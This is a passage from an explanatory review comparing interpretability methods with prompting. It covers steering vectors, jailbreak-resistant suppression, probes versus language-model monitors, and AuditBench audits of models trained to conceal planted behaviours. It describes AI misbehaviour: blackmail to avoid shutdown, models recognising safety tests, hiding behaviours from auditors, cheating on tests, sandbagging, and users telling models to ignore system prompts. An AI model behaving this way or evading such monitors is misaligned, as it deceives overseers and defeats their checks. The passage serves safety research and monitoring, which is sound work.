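Filtering also changed which concepts were scored, because each concept in the test comes with one feature and removing the feature removes the concept. The filtered scores average over the remaining concepts, while the AxBench scores for other methods average over all 500. Concepts with a strong output feature may be easier for every method. A like-for-like comparison would score prompting and the trained methods on the same remaining concepts, or find a better feature for each concept that the filter removed.

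Arad and colleagues also misdescribe the result at layer 20. They report that the autoencoder reached 90.7% of the best method's performance, apparently leaving out prompting and LoReFT. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored higher, at 0.630. Relative to ReFT-r1, the figure would be 86.7%.

Within the rerun, filtering still raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The output score therefore seems to identify features that steer better, even if the improvement partly reflects easier concepts. At both layers, the filtered score is about half the score that prompting achieved in AxBench.

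Later researchers have looked for better ways to choose which features to steer with. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token, and this beat the output score on all three models tested. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking only the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is suboptimal. This leaves out some features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour and steer about as well.

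*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) gives an example of why a feature's label is not enough to predict its effect on behaviour. Two features in a model both responded to the word "green" and promoted similar tokens. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for the numerical colour codes used in programming, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about the code for green.

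The researchers then tested whether such connections could predict which feature would steer behaviour. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, each containing one effective feature, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features within each group. On their scale, 0 means always ranking the effective feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw the tokens and later features that each one promotes. These results are preliminary and cover very few groups, but they suggest that the usual descriptions of features are little help in predicting which one will work.

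Researchers can also choose features by trying each one on sample instructions and keeping the best. They should then allow the same number of trials for choosing a prompt.

### Training vectors on preferences

The other way to improve steering is to learn a better direction. Wu, Yu and colleagues thought steering methods did poorly partly because of their training. The methods in AxBench learned to reproduce example answers. The new method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), learns from pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without.

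RePS trains a steering vector so that adding it to the model's activations makes an answer that includes the concept more likely, and removing its direction makes the ordinary answer more likely. BiPO, an earlier preference method, also constrained the steered model to stay close to the original. RePS drops this constraint because a steered answer is often one the original model would almost never give, such as programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

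The researchers gave each combination of intervention and training objective the same number of tuning runs. They also tested two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, on a smaller set of 100 concepts and with longer answers, so these models' scores, in the last two columns, are not comparable with the others.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
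|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector trained on example answers | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA trained with RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

Trained interventions now beat prompting on the smallest model, although the single vector does so only at layer 10. Prompting still scores higher on the larger models, where the best vector reaches about 83% of prompting's score on the 9B and 12B models and 82% on the 27B model. At layer 31 of the 9B model it reaches only 58%, so the choice of layer matters more than the choice of training objective.

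On the two largest models, RePS scores only 0.011 and 0.041 higher than a vector trained on example answers, so training on preferences explains little of how well vectors perform on these models. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that their more extensive tuning on these models improved every method. They also varied the steering strength at random during training, which made tuning easier.

A steering vector that does worse than a prompt could still be worth using if the two together do better than the prompt alone, so testing the combination may be more useful than comparing them separately. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which develops a form of steering that imitates the effect of a prompt, includes tests of the two together.

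When someone can name the concept, prompting remains the strongest steering method on all but the smallest models tested. These models are all small by current standards, so their scores don't show how large the gap between prompting and the other methods would be on the models that companies now deploy.

### When a user attacks the prompt

Suppression is the reverse task, in which a developer wants a model to avoid a concept even when users ask for it. Prompting was again the best method in ordinary use. On the 27B model it scored 1.258, against 1.031 for a vector trained with RePS.

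The ranking changed when users tried to override the developer's instruction. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained vectors for 20 simple rules about the content of answers, then wrote user messages telling the model to ignore its system prompt. They tried placing the system prompt both before and after the user's message.

| Method | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
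| System prompt after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The larger models follow instructions better, including instructions from an attacker. A vector is harder to override because it isn't text that a user can tell the model to ignore. The vector's advantage was less consistent on the 9B model, where it scored 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, below the 0.561 of a system prompt placed first. Against a different attack, which fills the prompt with examples of the rule being broken, the vector did about as well on the 12B model as a system prompt placed last.

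This is good evidence that vectors can resist attacks that defeat prompts, but a developer has other defences. The researchers did not test LoRA on suppression, although a user can't delete a change to the weights either. They also used simple programs to check compliance with these rules, and a developer could run such a program on every answer and generate a new answer whenever one broke the rule, without changing the model's activations.

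### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Prompting is also a poor substitute for an interpretability method when the problem is how the model interprets the prompt. Safety testers often put a model in an invented situation where it could do harm, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour may not predict what it would do in a real situation. Telling it "this is not a test" may not help, because it can doubt the statement, and an unusual reassurance may make it more suspicious.

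When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers therefore identified directions and features in its activations associated with recognising artificial situations, and suppressed them in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. According to Anthropic's system card, the model then mentioned being tested less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though at rates similar to or lower than those of earlier Claude models.

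This helped the people deciding whether to release the model. It suggested that the earlier good results depended partly on the model recognising the tests, but that the model behaved no worse than its predecessors when much of this recognition was removed. It does not show how often the model would misbehave in real use. Suppression may have been incomplete, since a model can stop mentioning a test while still recognising it. The intervention may also have impaired the model's judgement in other ways, which could itself increase misbehaviour.

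Anthropic published the result as part of an audit, not a comparison of methods, so it can't establish that steering was the best way to get this information. A comparison would include a prompt assuring the model that the situation is real, despite doubts that it would work. It would also include the same scenarios rewritten to look more realistic, with as many hours spent rewriting them as finding the directions. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show how much misbehaviour comes from disturbing the model at all. For each method, testers would need to measure how often the model mentions a test, how often it misbehaves, and how well it performs ordinary tasks.

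Goel and colleagues describe a related case with Claude Haiku 4.5, which generally recognises a blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. They found several features related to desperation and strengthened each in turn. Only the feature whose later connections suggested acting on desperation, rather than discussing it, made the model resort to blackmail. The features that had no effect serve as a partial control for the general disturbance that strengthening any feature might cause. The researchers did not compare strengthening the feature with using a prompt that describes the model as desperate. Such a prompt would be easy to try, but it would also change the scenario and could give the model another reason to suspect a test.

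## Comparisons of classifiers and monitors

A classifier decides whether a text has some property, such as being a harmful request. A monitor is a classifier that checks a model's conversations while people use it. Either can read the text itself or the model's activations. In AxBench, the best methods that read activations narrowly beat prompting at detecting concepts, but language models had written all the test texts. Classifiers in real use may have to learn from few or faulty labels and then handle unfamiliar inputs. Some researchers expected sparse autoencoders to be most useful under these conditions.

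### Sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some were simple, such as recognising whether an athlete plays basketball, and others were hard, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, with the core ones repeated on Llama-3.1-8B.

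All the classifiers used the activation at the last token of each text. The five baselines used this activation directly: logistic regression (a standard way to fit a linear probe), logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, a method based on decision trees, and a small neural network. The researchers tried ten settings for each baseline.

The sparse-autoencoder classifier converted the activation into features, kept the 16 or 128 whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The researchers hoped that a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

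| Condition | How the researchers created it | What the autoencoder classifiers added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 training examples, with balanced classes | A slight loss on average |
| Little data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | Between 5% and 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Wrong labels on up to half the training examples | No meaningful gain over logistic regression |
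| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with translated or otherwise altered test texts | Worse results overall than logistic regression |

One of the shifted tasks helps explain the last result. The classifier had to recognise texts containing the phrase "living room", and the autoencoder had a feature labelled as mentions of living rooms. This feature alone reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label was too broad, since the feature detected mentions of living rooms mainly in English.

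### Measuring what a new method adds

Someone who already has several good classifiers needs to know whether adding another would improve their results. The new method's average score doesn't show this, so Kantamneni and colleagues used a test they call the quiver of arrows. It relies on validation data, which are examples kept apart from both the training and test data.

1. For each dataset, score every existing method on the validation data.
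2. Choose the method with the highest validation score and record its score on the test data.
3. Add the new method to the set and choose again by the same rule.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second, and average the differences over all datasets.

In the invented example below, each cell gives a validation AUROC followed by a test AUROC.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | New method | Choice without it | Choice with it | Change in test score |
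|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.91 | Logistic regression | Logistic regression | 0 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.83, 0.82 | Logistic regression | New method | +0.03 |
| C | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.81, 0.80 | 0.86, 0.81 | Logistic regression | New method | −0.04 |

The new method has a slightly higher average test score than logistic regression (0.847 against 0.843), but adding it to the candidates chosen by validation score lowers the average test result by 0.003. It would have been the better choice on dataset A, but nobody could have known this from the validation data. A researcher who instead picked the method with the best test score on each dataset would report an average gain of 0.017 that no user could obtain.

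In ordinary conditions, the rule chose an autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets. With little or unbalanced data, it chose one for up to 40. Average test performance did not improve in either case, even though the autoencoder classifiers had scored best on the validation data for those datasets.

The test works only if the validation data resemble the test data. They don't when the validation labels are wrong or the test texts come from a different source, so in those two conditions the researchers compared one autoencoder classifier directly with logistic regression. They also acknowledge that entering several versions of a method can hurt it, because each version is another chance for a misleadingly high validation score. But the best autoencoder classifier also lost to the best baseline in a direct comparison. The autoencoders even had a small advantage, because the researchers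 had used test scores to decide which autoencoders to use and how many features to keep.

### Reading one token or the whole text

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that autoencoder features slightly outperformed ordinary activations on a dataset about biological weapons. Their classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. The baseline did the same with each number in the activation, but a single number usually has no meaning of its own, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline works poorly.

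They replaced it with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The autoencoder's share of wins depended heavily on the input available to each method.

| Autoencoder classifier | Baseline | Datasets where the autoencoder won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or whole text | Last token or attention probe | 8.7% |

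Someone who stopped the comparison at the second row would have credited the autoencoder with an advantage that came partly from reading more of the text. However, the differences may involve only a few tasks. The paper reports 60 datasets, but the percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46.

The same thing happened when the researchers used autoencoders to find faults in datasets. One feature that responds to ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models then differed from 25% of the labels. But the researchers later found that ordinary logistic regression also exposed the problem.

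The feature was more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences that the language models flagged as mislabelled, presumably because logistic regression had partly learned to reproduce the labelling errors. But across all the corrected labels, the two were about equally accurate.

The researchers' view changed as they improved their baselines. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. The researchers also compared eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs produced slightly better classifiers, but the trend was not statistically significant.

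### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the experiment behind Marks's exchange with Neel Nanda. They wanted to detect when users were asking for something harmful, including through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They expected a classifier based on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than a linear probe that could use the whole activation.

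The classifiers' training set had 4,046 prompts, with the harmful ones from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. A separate set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources. It included two jailbreaks absent from the training set and harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful prompt in capital letters. The classifiers read layer 20 of the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-9B.

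The linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A classifier based on a single autoencoder feature did not fit the training set. With about 20 features, it fitted the training set and handled similar prompts well, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set. Further training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

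The autoencoders also seemed to lose relevant information. The team trained linear probes on each autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations and compared them with probes trained on the original activations. On familiar test prompts, using the reconstruction lowered the AUROC by only about 0.002. On unfamiliar prompts, the AUROC fell by 0.048 with the original autoencoder and by 0.039 after training on chat data.

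The linear probe scored almost perfectly, so the autoencoders could at best have matched it. The experiment is good evidence that they did worse than the probe on this task, but it could not have shown an advantage on harder ones. It also did not include a language model that read the prompts, so it doesn't show whether the task required activations.

The autoencoders probably also improved the linear probe's results on unfamiliar prompts. While inspecting autoencoder features, the team noticed that only the harmless prompts included questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by recognising question marks. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. The team thinks they could eventually have found the problem without the autoencoders, since Kantamneni and colleagues had found a similar flaw by looking at the tokens that most activated an ordinary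 probe.

### What the autoencoders' failure shows

Marks objected that nobody used an understanding of the features in this experiment. An algorithm selected them, and the classifier would have worked the same way if the features had no labels. He would consider the experiment a fair test of interpretability if people read the features and decided which ones the classifier could use, as in SHIFT.

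He also thought the result showed a limit of interpretability in general more than a flaw in autoencoders. This is hard to reconcile with his first point, because an experiment that used no human understanding provides little evidence about what human understanding can achieve. Perhaps he meant only that even perfect features might not have made a better classifier, which he also argued.

Nanda replied that this experiment was only one of his reasons for losing confidence in autoencoders. They had also failed at several other tasks, researchers kept finding defects in them, and their few successes seemed niche or contrived. His colleagues disagreed about how much weight the harmful-intent result deserved, but he still counted it against autoencoders.

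Kantamneni and colleagues ran a test close to the one Marks wanted, but with a language model in place of a person. For three of the tasks with altered test texts, OpenAI's o1 model ranked eight features by how relevant their written labels were to the task. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third seemed to need all eight features. The gains from using the labels were much smaller than the loss caused by the altered texts.

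Smith and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for their result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The autoencoders may have missed or blurred the concepts it depends on. The autoencoders may also represent misleading patterns just as clearly as useful ones. Later work makes the second explanation more plausible. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features and found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than this data, and no one knows their true features.

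Another possibility, raised by a reader who commented on the team's results, is that the model has its own concept that largely overlaps with what the benchmark's creators call harmful intent but differs in some cases. A feature that captured the model's concept perfectly would then lose points whenever the two differed. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. The model's behaviour would then determine the correct answer, so a more accurate account of its concepts should be more useful.

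### Probes against language-model monitors

All these experiments compared one way of reading activations with another. A company choosing a monitor will also consider having a language model read the conversation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with language-model monitors on how well they recognise conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment.

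The probes use activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers trained them on conversations written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six datasets from other sources, including medical records and discussions of mental health. GPT-4o also supplied the labels, which mostly agreed with human judgements on samples the researchers checked.

The baselines were Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave some of them only an instruction and fine-tuned others on the same synthetic conversations. For each prompted model, they tried four prompts on separate development data and kept the best. They scored prompted models by comparing the probabilities of two fixed answers, which gave a score even when a model would have refused to reply.

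The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to medium-sized language models, while the largest prompted models did better. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. When each method could wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, both methods would produce 99 false alarms, but the language model would catch 12 more high-stakes conversations.

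The probes overtook the best prompted model after the researchers trained them further on examples from the datasets used for testing. As few as 32 such examples noticeably improved the probes. But the researchers did not fine-tune the language models on these examples or include any in the prompts. The comparison therefore shows that probes can benefit from a few relevant examples, but not that they benefit more than language models would.

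### Why accuracy needs a cost axis

The probes in this study require far less computation to run. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter monitor uses about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, while an attention probe uses about 16,000.

This assumes that the monitored model has already computed the activations while answering the user. A developer monitoring its own model can reuse those activations. Using the same probe on another model's conversations would require running all the text through Llama-3.3-70B, which would take about as much compute as using that model as a monitor.

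The amount of compute the language model needs also depends on how people use it. If Llama-3.3-70B is both the monitored model and the monitor, a developer could add a question to the end of the existing conversation and reuse most of the computation. With a 50-token question after 1,000 tokens of conversation, the compute needed would fall to about a twentieth, which is still more than 400,000 times what the probe needs. The researchers mention this option but did not test how it would affect accuracy.

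Such differences can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Suppose a company handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A language-model monitor costs one cent per conversation and catches 90% of the dangerous ones it reads. A probe costs almost nothing and catches 70%. The company could also build a cascade, in which the probe scores every conversation and passes the 100,000 most suspicious ones to the language model. If those include 95 of the dangerous ones, the expected results are as follows.

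| Monitor | Dangerous conversations caught with $1,000 a day | Caught with $10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 9 | 90 |
| Probe alone | 70 | 70 |
| Probe followed by language model | About 86 | 90 |

With a budget of $1,000, the language model can read only a tenth of the conversations, so the probe catches far more despite being less accurate. The language model catches more than the probe when the budget is $10,000, which is enough to read every conversation. A single accuracy figure for each method would not show that the better choice depends on the budget. A plot of accuracy against cost per query is more useful, and a method is worth considering only if no other method is both cheaper and at least as accurate.

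A cascade appears on such a plot as a curve. Its cost per query is c_p + d·c_m, where c_p and c_m are the costs of the probe and the language model, and d is the share of queries passed on to the language model. Raising d from 0 to 1 moves the system from using the probe alone to using both on every query.

McKenzie and colleagues plotted these curves for several monitors. Adding a probe to a monitor typically gave the same performance at a half to a third of the cost, and the cascade sometimes outperformed both the probe and the monitor alone. With the strongest monitor, the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, the cascade saved money but did not improve the best score.

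Their rule for choosing which conversations to pass to the language model may not work in practice. It selects those closest to the probe's median score. In their tests half the conversations were high-stakes, so the median was a reasonable guess at where the probe was least certain. If only one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, nearly all conversations near the median are ordinary, and a cascade should select from the highest-scoring ones instead.

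### Probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran a more demanding comparison at Google DeepMind of ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests resemble legitimate security questions, and an attacker can hide one among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. Training on such long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on both.

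The baselines were three Gemini models that read the prompt and gave a verdict. The results are weighted combinations of nine error rates. The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. But the published totals fit the individual error rates if missed attacks have a weight of 2 instead of 5. The last column applies the stated weights to the same error rates.

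| Classifier | Missed attacks in long prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Published total error | Total with the stated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% | 4.1% |
| New probe with the lowest published error | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.50% | 3.6% |
| Probe that the team selected | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% | 4.2% |
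| Ordinary attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% | 6.7% |
| Linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% | 12.3% |

Flash has the lowest error under both weightings. The paper claims at one point that one of its probes outperforms all the language models, but its results contradict this. Whether Pro or the best new probe ranks higher depends on the weighting. Pro rarely raises a false alarm but misses more attacks, so it does better when missed attacks count for less.

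These results also suggest that a probe's success on one kind of unfamiliar data is weak evidence about how it will do on another. In earlier tests, a linear probe was almost perfect at recognising harmful intent behind new jailbreaks, and attention probes did best at finding high-stakes conversations. But on long prompts, the linear probe missed nearly every attack because it averages over all the tokens, so a short malicious request has little effect on its score. The new probes instead base their scores on the most suspicious part of the prompt.

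The team tuned the probes more than the language models. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, searched about 2,500 further designs automatically, and set each probe's threshold to minimise the weighted error on validation data. The language models had one prompt and no adjustable threshold, though eight alternative prompts did not perform significantly better. The team could have used the probability of each verdict as a score and set a threshold on it to minimise the same weighted error.

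Accounting for cost changes the ranking here too. The team estimates that its selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Passing about 8% of queries from this probe to Flash produced a lower error than using either alone. A cheaper version of this combination, which cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash, still did slightly better than Flash alone. Pro was worse value than Flash at every cost. The selected probe is both cheaper and more accurate than Flash Lite.

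The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. Most of the error bars overlap, and the team found the best point on the curve by trying different thresholds on the test data. The team considers this harmless because it varied only one setting, but it can still make the lowest error look slightly too low. The cost saving is too large for these problems to explain. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

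Neither study settles whether probes can detect things that no reader of the text could. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues, which found that probes defend better than language-model monitors against attacks written in a cipher. A model that has learned the cipher may understand a request that its monitor cannot read. To test whether the advantage comes from the activations, researchers would need to compare the probes with a text monitor whose model also knows the cipher.

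## Comparisons in audits for hidden behaviour

Unlike someone building a monitor, an auditor does not know in advance what is wrong with a model, and the model may deny that anything is. To compare auditing methods, researchers train a model organism not to admit its planted behaviour, then ask an investigator agent to identify the behaviour. The agent is a language model that questions the model organism and may have other tools.

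### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues built the 56 models in AuditBench from Llama 3.3 70B and gave each model one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and treats everyone else normally.

The researchers used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to teach the model to hide it, producing four versions of each behaviour. Half the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

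At this stage, the models trained on documents still admitted what they did on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%, according to the summary that Sheshadri and colleagues published in March 2026. The researchers then used another language model to get confessions from the models, both with ordinary prompts and by prefilling their answers, and rewrote those answers to remove the admissions. They fine-tuned half the models on the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also trains a model away from the original confessions. The KTO models confessed less often than the fine-tuned ones.

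The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always set a system prompt, send messages and continue a conversation. In every condition except the baseline, it also gets one further tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judges whether any of them is right. The investigator ran 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, so every overall success rate is based on 896 investigations.

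### What each tool added

Three of the black-box tools change how the agent samples from the target: prefilling, user sampling and text completion. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue raw text outside any conversation. In the scaffolded versions, a second copy of Haiku writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. A fourth tool supplies summaries from Petri, an open-source system in which one language model invents scenarios for the target and another scores the conversations.

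The five white-box tools are a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two steering vectors. One vector comes from the difference between honest and dishonest answers, and the other from that between answers with confessional and ordinary openings.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
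| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| The other four white-box tools, on average | About 39% |

The last figure is an inference from the rate for honesty steering and the average changes reported for all five white-box tools. Activation oracles and the confession-based vector were the strongest of the five. On models trained on documents and then given ordinary fine-tuning, each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The autoencoder and the logit lens added little on any type of model, and honesty steering made results worse on every type.

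A baseline of 35.5% is high for models that rarely confess. In the comments on the post by Sheshadri and colleagues, an exchange between a reader and the researchers gives three reasons. The training against confession had worked on many behaviours but not at all on others, allowing ten guesses made the test lenient, and it is hard for a model to hide a behaviour when asked unfamiliar questions. Flattery, for instance, is visible in the answers whether or not the model admits to it.

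The way a model was trained mattered as much as the choice of tool.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Average change from adding a white-box tool | Success with scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Fine-tuning | +6.7 points | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Fine-tuning | +0.9 points | About 31% for both conversation rows together |
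| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points | See above |

The 31% follows from the overall rate, since each training method accounts for half the models. Scaffolded text completion therefore owes its large lead almost entirely to models that learned from documents. When such a model continues raw text, it may produce something like its training documents, which describe the behaviour outright. If a model learned its behaviour another way, an auditor would have no such documents to recover. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and then went through KTO, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat and none beat it by more than 2.1 points, so neither kind of access has a meaningful lead for those models.

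### Scaffolding on both sides

Plain prefilling did no better than ordinary chat, while scaffolded prefilling scored 16 points higher. The agent had the same access to the target in both cases, so the difference came from the scaffold. Adding access to the target's internals changed the average success rate by less than a point across the five white-box tools and all 56 models. If a tester compared scaffolded prefilling with an unprocessed list of autoencoder features, most of the difference might come from the scaffold.

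The white-box tools had some scaffolding too. The researchers used Haiku to discard incoherent groups of autoencoder features, and they tuned thresholds and steering strengths on the 12 development models. But the autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle each returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts, and the agent could not choose different ones. If the agent suspected that a model favoured Russia's interests, one of the 14 behaviours, it could give a scaffolded black-box tool that suspicion as a hint and get 100 relevant samples, but it could not check which autoencoder features were active when the model discussed sanctions.

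The token limit also favoured the scaffolded tools, because it counts only what the agent writes, not what the tools return. An agent can get a batch of 100 answers from a scaffolded tool with one short call, while an agent with only ordinary chat has to write each question itself.

Two further conditions would make the comparison easier to interpret. One is scaffolded chat, in which the helper writes 100 ordinary questions without prefilling or other special sampling. This would show how much of the 16 to 22 points comes from asking more questions. The other is a white-box tool that accepts a hint, generates relevant prompts and returns filtered readings. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the scaffold matters as much as the underlying access, and they think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

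### Why useful output often failed to help

Running the agent is expensive, so the researchers developed their tools with cheaper tests. They ran a tool on its own and asked a language model whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the agent's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the target's response, it often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway.

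A tool can also distract the agent using it. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat. They recognised a model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and agents spent their effort on these false leads.

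In other runs the agent had good evidence but failed to recognise what it meant. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that works only for the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Agents also misinterpreted black-box evidence. Petri's summaries directly described how another model grows more enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook this for sycophancy.

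Tests in which a judge checks a tool's output for evidence are more favourable to the tool than tests in which an agent must use it, partly because the judge knows the hidden behaviour. A feature about programming formats is much easier to recognise as relevant once you know about the cheating. A tester should therefore report both whether the output contains evidence and whether agents find it. If the output contains no evidence, a better agent won't help. If agents miss evidence that is there, the fault may lie in the presentation or in the agent, so the low score is less informative about the tool.

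The autoencoder clearly helped the agent audit one model, but other tools helped more. This model is sceptical of AI regulation when users discuss specific laws. In the version that learned from documents and had ordinary fine-tuning, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. A comparison with chat alone would have missed these better results. For the model that favours Anthropic researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. Scaffolded user sampling did, because the target wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

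### Training against questioning alone

The researchers trained the models to resist questioning but did nothing to hide the behaviours in the models' activations, which should favour white-box tools. A commenter on the post by Sheshadri and colleagues had thought the design slightly unfair to black-box methods for this reason, and was surprised that white-box methods still mostly did not do better. The commenter took the result as meaningful evidence against this use of interpretability, but still thought such methods were fairly likely to help detect coherent misalignment.

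Another reader agreed, but distinguished today's tools from everything that access to activations might allow. This reader saw the result mainly as evidence against the methods tested and against the idea that the field has made much progress. They thought it was weaker evidence against white-box auditing in general, because researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible, but conceded that it is still a reason to expect less from further attempts of the same kind.

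The advantage for white-box tools was probably smaller than it looks. The training targeted confessions that the researchers obtained with prompts and prefilled answers. It did not cover text completion or user sampling, which were the two best tools. Scaffolded prefilling, which uses a method the training did target, came third but was still far ahead of ordinary chat.

The training may also have weakened the white-box tools indirectly. Three of them read activations while the model answered generic investigative questions, the kind it had learned to deflect. If a model can deflect a question without representing its hidden behaviour, its activations at that moment contain little evidence of the behaviour. The drop from +6.7 to −3.5 points between the two groups of document-trained models fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. It would be fairer to test the tools on activations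 recorded while the model was showing the behaviour, but an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour can't easily arrange that.

The 14 behaviours also show up in what the models write under the right conditions. Black-box methods may do worse when the fault is something the model fails to do. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

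### Models that keep a secret

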